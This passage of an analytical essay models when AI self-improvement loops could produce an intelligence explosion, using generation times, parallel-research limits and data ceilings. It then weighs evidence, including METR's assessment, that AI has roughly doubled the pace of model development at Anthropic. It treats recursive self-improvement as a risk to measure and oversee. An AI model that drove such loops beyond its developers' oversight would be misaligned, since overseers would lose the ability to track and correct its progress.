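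Rising difficulty adds little to the four-year total. If each doubling takes 15 per cent more research than the last, roughly the historical figure for transistor counts, the doublings take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, totalling 4.7 years. A manufacturing delay matters far more. If every new generation of computers takes an extra year to produce, however fast the researchers think, the first four doublings take 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 years. The first ten take 14 years instead of just under four, and there is no date at which speed becomes infinite.

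### Why a fixed wait rules out infinity

Most models of an intelligence explosion use a continuous growth equation in which each improvement speeds up research immediately, with no such wait. Ord instead models the process one generation at a time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every generation takes three months and that each system's ability is the square of its predecessor's. Starting from 2, ability rises to 4, then 16, then 256. It passes four billion after 15 months and reaches about 10^77 after two years. This is faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations have passed (eight in the first two years) and squaring a finite number gives another finite number.

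To reach infinity by some date, a loop has to complete infinitely many generations before then. Ord proves that the generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and that the gains must also add up without limit.

| Time for each generation, in years | Gain from each generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, ... | Ability is squared | About 10^77 after two years, but finite at every date |
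| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | Ability is squared | Finite at every date, because the times add up without limit |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... units | Infinitely many generations in two years, but a total gain of only 2 units |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1 unit every time | Infinite after two years |

The times in the second row shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. The first thousand generations take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work Ord describes, found that an explosion of Solomonoff's kind fails if the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, but works if it is n² times as fast. The times are then 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to only 1.64 years.

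We can tell little about a loop's speed from whether it reaches infinity. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to ability. This meets both conditions for reaching infinity in a finite time. But if the first generation takes a year, ability rises by only about ten units in the first ten years, and infinity is about a century away. The squaring loop gets to 10^77 in two years, though it never reaches infinity. For deciding where to put effort, the next few generations matter much more than whether the equation contains an infinity.

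Generation time also matters when gains shrink from one system to the next. If each system passes on nine tenths of its gain, one unit of improvement eventually becomes ten, and about half of that total has arrived by the seventh system. Getting from the first system to the seventh takes nine years if systems are 18 months apart, and a year and a half if they are three months apart.

### What measurements can show

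Ord warns that measurements over a short period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because both of his conditions depend on the whole future course of the loop. In his example, an AI system's ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and many people would conclude that an explosion had begun. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, ability would be 310 times as high after a year but still finite at every date.

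This applies to estimates of loop strength too. Ord regards a value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. It would also help to know whether the value is rising and how far generation times can fall, so he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. The problem is less serious for the return on effort, because a good measurement of today's loop strength could still be a fair guide to the next generation or two, even if it is no guide to the twentieth.

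He also warns that some measures can reach infinity without anything becoming infinitely intelligent. A system that completes 99 per cent of its tasks correctly makes one mistake in every 100 tasks on average. At 99.9 per cent, it makes one in 1,000. At 100 per cent, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, although the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. The same applies to METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate drops below a chosen level. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples.

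Algorithmic efficiency could have the same weakness. Ord notes that even with unlimited effective computing power, today's designs and training methods might not do well at tasks whose results are hard to grade.

The choice of scale matters less for this question than it did for Elo ratings. If a quantity grows without limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm, so changing between the two scales doesn't affect whether there is an infinity. It can still affect whether growth is faster than exponential.

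Ord adds that progress could be dangerously fast without any of this. If AI only made research ten times as fast as people could alone, each year would bring a decade of progress. Such a loop would not accelerate after the initial jump, but the return on creating it would be very large.

### How short a generation could become

The time it takes to produce the next generation varies widely across AI development. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord estimates that designing better pretraining takes months and that developing a successor to the machines that print the finest chip patterns takes decades. The quickest cycles improve only a small part of the whole, so he expects their gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

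He thinks AI could shorten many of these times substantially, but that each has a minimum. Growth would then be faster than exponential only while generation times were falling. If each generation still improved ability by a constant percentage once those times reached their minimum, growth would become a very fast exponential and later level off.

In Burtsev's model, when research is very fast, the development cycle becomes the bottleneck, and an extra improvement is multiplied by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2, it can grow by a factor of up to 1.2^4, or 2.1, in a year if the cycle takes three months, and up to 1.2^12, or 8.9, if it takes one month. Adding researchers can't raise either limit unless they shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

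Training is probably the longest unavoidable wait in the software loop. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more, and they know of no direct evidence about how much such waits would slow progress. But a company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can train an equally capable model in half the time, if it doesn't use the gain to train a better one.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this trade to estimate the delay. Its central guess is that the pace of software research doubles after about five doublings of efficiency. The company needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time and so double the pace of the whole cycle, which means acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling of efficiency is enough to double the pace of research, the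 company needs two to double the pace of the whole cycle, and acceleration takes twice as long.

A simple simulation in the same research note gives a much larger delay. It starts with fully automated research, progress about ten times as fast as in 2025, and a training run that still takes 100 days. In one version, efficiency reaches infinity after about five months without retraining and about 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days, the time with retraining falls to ten months. The first estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, whereas the simulation assumes that automation arrives before they have done so. Which assumption is more accurate depends on how suddenly AI takes over the research.

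Neither calculation includes a minimum length for a training run, so Ord's objection applies to the infinities in both. The calculations are more useful as estimates of the first year or two. Companies may avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this can produce.

### When extra researchers have to wait

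In Jones's equation, adding researchers always speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

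Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model. He means whatever lets researchers divide their work, do it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because the engineers could test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Progress depends on the number of researchers available or the number this technology can put to use at once, whichever is smaller. If a company has a million AI researchers but can usefully employ only 10,000 at once, the other 990,000 add nothing.

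Part of the limit comes from experiments. Many steps in a training run need the result of the step before, so adding chips lets a company do more runs at once but doesn't make each run shorter. The rest comes from coordination, since a million researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and keep up with one another's results.

What happens after automation depends on how quickly the limit rises:

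- If it rises at least as fast as the effective supply of researchers, the standard model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In that case, an r above 1 in the historical record is not enough to predict an explosion, because human teams may never have been large enough to reach the limit. Trammell himself thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs.

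AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share their experiment records instantly, and Trammell expects this to raise the limit a lot, but only once. Solomonoff was more optimistic, arguing in an afterthought to his 1985 article that a machine with n times the capacity would do far more than n times as much science, because its parts could share every detail of their thinking, whereas human scientists mostly have to talk. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

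He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit rises. Researchers could study this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and the same amount of time. The group size at which extra agents stopped helping would show where the limit is. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily developers can raise the limit.

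### Where improvement runs out

A loop can weaken long before it reaches a limit. In Burtsev's example of a finite limit, research gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left. If the feedback otherwise stays the same, the reproduction number falls in proportion to that distance. A loop that starts at 2 falls to the threshold of 1 halfway to the limit, and one that starts at 1.2 falls to it a sixth of the way there.

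Estimates of how far algorithms can improve before gains stop are mostly guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 years of progress suggests. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network might use a computer much less efficiently than some completely different design.

Mathematicians can sometimes find an exact limit on how much an algorithm can improve. Neural networks do most of their calculations by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and other methods have a lower exponent. But the answer contains n² numbers, and any method has to write them all down, so no system, however intelligent, can get the exponent below 2.

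This limit need not affect how fast anyone trains a model. An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger, but it leaves out a constant multiplier that can be enormous. For example, a method that takes a million times n^2.25 steps would beat the ordinary method only when the matrices have more than 100 million rows. A matrix that size contains 10^16 numbers, a thousand times as many as a model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers. Developers can also make training cheaper despite the limit, by using less precise numbers or designing networks that need fewer multiplications.

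Chips have a similar pair of limits, one set by silicon and another, which may be much higher, set by physics. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the software loop has the shortest delays and the chip production loop has the longest, because it needs new factories. Davidson and colleagues judged the chip production loop the most likely to sustain acceleration, even though it is the slowest to start.

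Data could run short sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. Developers also improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate difficult work, but these demonstrations become less useful once AI is better than the experts. Automatic checking can replace the experts in mathematics and programming, but in biology checking may require slow and expensive experiments.

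In an article on data, Forethought argues that these problems would slow a software explosion, but that it would still accelerate. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. No such material will exist for a technique that an AI has just invented, so AI would have to write its own each time. But if this made every step 50 per cent longer, efficiency doublings that would have taken 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months would take 18, 16 and 14.3 months, and each would still be shorter than the last.

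That reasoning holds only if the handicap stays about the same. If it grew by more than about 12 per cent with each doubling, the doublings in this example would get longer instead. Forethought expects AI to overcome much of the problem by inventing methods that learn from far fewer examples. This is plausible, since one learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both chess and Go, but nobody knows how hard such methods will be to find.

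Physical resources set the most distant limits. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow, with resources growing at most with the cube of the time spent expanding. After a thousand years, cubic growth amounts to only 0.3 per cent a year. Even unlimited resources wouldn't let a perfect reasoner learn everything without experiments or predict every chaotic system.

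A ceiling also limits the value of a head start, because a laboratory that began a year later can catch up after the leader's progress levels off. Once it does, the only advantage of the earlier improvement is the benefit people got from having it sooner.

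## How much AI has already sped up AI research

The value of an earlier improvement depends on whether AI actually speeds up later ones. The most direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was only a few per cent. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb, reaching eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026.

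### Eight times as much code

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Engineers and researchers do much more than write code, and some of the extra code has little value. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code.

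People also have to review the code Claude writes, and Anthropic says this has become a new bottleneck. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found that a 180 per cent rise in coding led to only 30 per cent more releases.

An eightfold rise in code is still some evidence of faster research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert it into labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI help. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, and that AI speeds up only coding. If coding and other work count equally, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive.

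The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, which is surprising given how much this mattered for experiments and chips. If code replaces other work badly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would move most of their time to other work. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they would have to code 23 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.75. If the elasticity is 3, they would spend nearly all their time coding, only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift would be 3.07. The volume of code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time, so it narrows the range of possible uplifts more than a measurement of coding speed would.

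The calculation depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic now writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same work, near the middle of that range, its real output has risen 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of about 2. His central estimate is 2.5, which he describes as his opinion and not METR's.

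Labour uplift is much larger than the speed-up in progress, because research also needs experiments and because some progress comes simply from bigger training runs. Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, in the post from Redwood Research, allows for both:

speed-up in algorithmic progress = labour uplift^0.55 × growth in experiment compute^0.45

speed-up in overall progress = ⅔ × speed-up in algorithmic progress + ⅓

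The second line assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of progress and larger training runs for the rest. With no extra compute, Kwa's 2.5 becomes 1.66 for algorithms and 1.44 overall. So with eight times as much code, models might improve about 1.4 times as fast.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress would require a 3.7-fold labour uplift at 0.7 and a 21-fold uplift at 0.3.

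Anthropic's tests of Claude as a researcher are even harder to convert into an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. In one test, Claude has to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up it achieved rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

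In the comparison where Claude Mythos Preview beat researchers on 64 per cent of decisions, Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

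Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

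The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. To calculate the index, METR also has to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, which affects how large a gain at the top of the scale appears. Other assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Chalmers had the same problem with measuring intelligence, but here the choice of scale determines whether the result shows much acceleration at all.

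When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, which would make its own scores a better guide to real progress than the combined scores. The public data don't show which explanation is right. If the first is, part of the measured acceleration at Anthropic isn't real.

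METR's overall judgement of "about twice" is therefore based on more than the index. The team says neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would surprise it, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central figure.

### How much of the change AI caused

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring well, buying chips faster or happening on a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80 per cent. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

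That 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the core of model training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life".

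METR also looked for bottlenecks and, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, found no obvious one that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year. This bears directly on the shortages of experiments and human judgement that might weaken the loop. It would be among the most important findings in the assessment if outsiders could check it, but they can't because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding is also weaker evidence about what will happen after that year.

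The redactions go much further. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and measurements taken during training. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. That is believable, since competitors would value a list of which methods worked, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the case. METR seems fairly credible, because it criticised the redactions openly even though it noted that it could lose access to companies in future by doing so.

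### Just below two, or about two

In August 2026, three months before METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In April, it had said publicly that the speedup was well short of a doubling. By August, SiliconANGLE reported, it was "less confident" that the speedup was still below that level.

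METR also read the private version. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but said the factor might plausibly have passed 2 already. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

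Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this factor of 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has since crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

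The dispute over 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for the return on effort, since other reasonable assumptions change METR's estimate by far more. The two baselines also differ. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had a slow stretch before late 2025, which METR considers possible, the same recent progress would give a higher factor against METR's baseline than against the policy's.

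### What a doubling implies about researchers

Unlike Kwa, Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Her estimate is much higher than Kwa's.

Cotra starts with the growth in overall capability, which comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, the speed-up must come entirely from algorithms. If algorithms used to account for two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. If they accounted for half, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

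Next she assumes that labour and experiment compute count equally towards finding better algorithms, and that extra labour can always make up for a lack of experiments. Research speed is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that makes progress faster also uses up the easier ideas faster, while its human staff grows at about the old rate. AI then has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. She suggests that after several months the uplift might have to be about 10.

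A rough calculation supports the size of that correction at the low end of her range. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort used to triple each year. If algorithms improve at twice the old rate for half a year, they use up an extra half-year of ideas, and making up for that takes 3^0.5, or 1.7, times as much research effort. If labour counts for half and compute grows as before, that requires three times as much labour, which raises the uplift from 4 to 12. If algorithms have to improve three times as fast, the same reasoning gives a figure far above 10, which is a reason to doubt either the rate at which ideas get harder or the size of the speed-up.

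Cotra describes an uplift of 10 as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. She stresses that the number is very uncertain. The table shows how much it depends on METR's starting figure, before any correction for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration and that algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of past progress.

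| Overall pace compared with the old one | Part due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.3 to 6 |
| 2.9 times | 2.5 | 3.3 to 4 | 11 to 16 |

Kwa's figure of 2.5 fits the row for 1.4 almost exactly. It covers only coding in the spring, so it could be right even if the uplift from all kinds of help was much higher by October. But the volume of code gives no particular reason to prefer Cotra's figure of 10 to a more modest acceleration.

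The labour required also depends on how easily it can substitute for the compute used in experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.71, the value Epoch AI took from manufacturing, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 11 times the labour instead of 6, and making them improve three times as fast takes 22 times instead of 9. Researchers would have to be working implausibly fast. So if METR's doubling is real and mostly due to AI, it is some evidence that experiments constrain research less than the more pessimistic estimates suggested.

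### Polls and graded tests

Cotra is somewhat reassured that her figure agrees with the staff's own reports. In October, employees used emoji reactions to answer informal polls on the company's Slack, and said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

There are also reasons to doubt earlier polls. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came from a March 2026 poll of 130 people, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Greenblatt guessed at the time that the real labour uplift was about 1.55-fold. The question may explain part of the gap. Someone whose current tasks would take four times as long without AI is not necessarily four times as productive, because without AI they would choose different tasks.

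In May, METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. This shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, though the error may be different today, because those developers had much less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, and much weaker models.

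Test scores avoid this problem but have others. Developers can tune models to the tests, consciously or not. METR notes that current models increasingly reach the maximum scores, which makes the best ones hard to compare. The tests also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. In a March 2026 study included in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests.

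Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the length of the tasks AI can handle, either. METR (2026) explains in a note on its time-horizon measurements that a system that can handle tasks twice as long may need people to step in half as often, but each failure is probably more complicated and takes longer to fix.

The index can also understate progress. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" scores only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, a gap that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model could stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. If the abilities most useful for building AI are improving faster than abilities on average, the index understates the feedback, and Anthropic's progress is "narrow" and may be worth less to everyone else.

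### Faster progress without faster researchers

Another explanation is that developers have recently found a method that scales well, reinforcement learning, and have not yet exhausted it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the time horizons METR measures now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that this growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A developer that starts with very little reinforcement learning can increase it a hundredfold cheaply, but once it makes up much of the budget, increasing it further is as expensive as any other increase in compute.

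Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, adds that the Epoch index sped up at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers any real help. This is a good reason not to credit AI with the acceleration of 2024, but a weaker objection to METR's result, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and so includes nearly all of that faster period. The 2024 acceleration does show that progress can almost double in speed without help from AI, which makes the 80 per cent attribution harder to accept on trust. METR could check for a shift towards reinforcement learning because it saw how Anthropic had divided its training compute among different kinds of training, but the public can't make that check.

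The same measurement from several companies would help. The figure of 1.4 covers other developers' models, but it doesn't measure how much of the change AI caused at any of them. The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold, which shows how heavily its staff use AI but not how much they gain from it. In a joint statement in Clark's newsletter, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence say that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". This belief is worth taking seriously because it comes from people who see the internal data, but it is a forecast. Anthropic may also be unusual, since it has concentrated on coding more than most competitors and was growing very quickly.

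### A single jump or a rising pace

None of these figures alone shows that the speed-up is causing further speed-up. For example, if a hypothetical company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and gained 20 last year, at least three different histories could explain the increase.

| What happened | Total gain after one year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 10 points, then the old pace | 20 | 30 | 40 |
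| The pace doubled and stays there | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| The pace doubles every year | 20 | 60 | 140 |

The dates of individual models within the first year can help distinguish a single jump from a faster trend, but only if there are enough models and their scores are accurate. Mowshowitz notes that with Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. METR's access to unreleased models made that reading less likely. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and these models lie closer to a faster trend than to a single jump followed by the old trend. METR dated each of them by the day most employees gained access to it.

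The data favour a lasting rise in pace over a single jump, though not decisively. They can't yet show whether the pace is still rising. METR's figure is an average over about a year, and it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too imprecise to reveal a change within that year. The estimates rose from "well short" of 2 in April to "about twice" in November, but they come from different methods and sets of models, so the increase doesn't show that the pace itself rose.

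Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find, which implies that the uplift from AI must be growing, since keeping up double the old pace for a year would require AI to help more at the end than at the beginning. The staff's estimates rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, which fits this, though the two polls are so different that the comparison may be weak evidence. Even if the uplift is growing, it could be only just enough to hold the pace steady.

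This would not have to mean an explosion, because a loop below the threshold also speeds up progress. METR's main estimate implies that algorithms are improving 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast because of AI. If growth had already settled at that rate, the multiplier 1/(1 − loop strength) would put the loop strength between 0.5 and 0.6, close to what the staff's fourfold estimate implied. But a stronger loop could produce the same speedup in its first year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mainly on whether the acceleration does compound, which a single year of data can't establish.

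Another year or two of data would help a great deal, if METR or a similar group can repeat the measurement. If Anthropic's staff keep getting better models, training compute grows as before, and the pace stays near twice the old rate, the loop is probably below the threshold. If the pace instead climbs to three or four times the old rate under the same conditions, and the increases come soonest after staff get the most capable models, that would be hard to explain without strong feedback.
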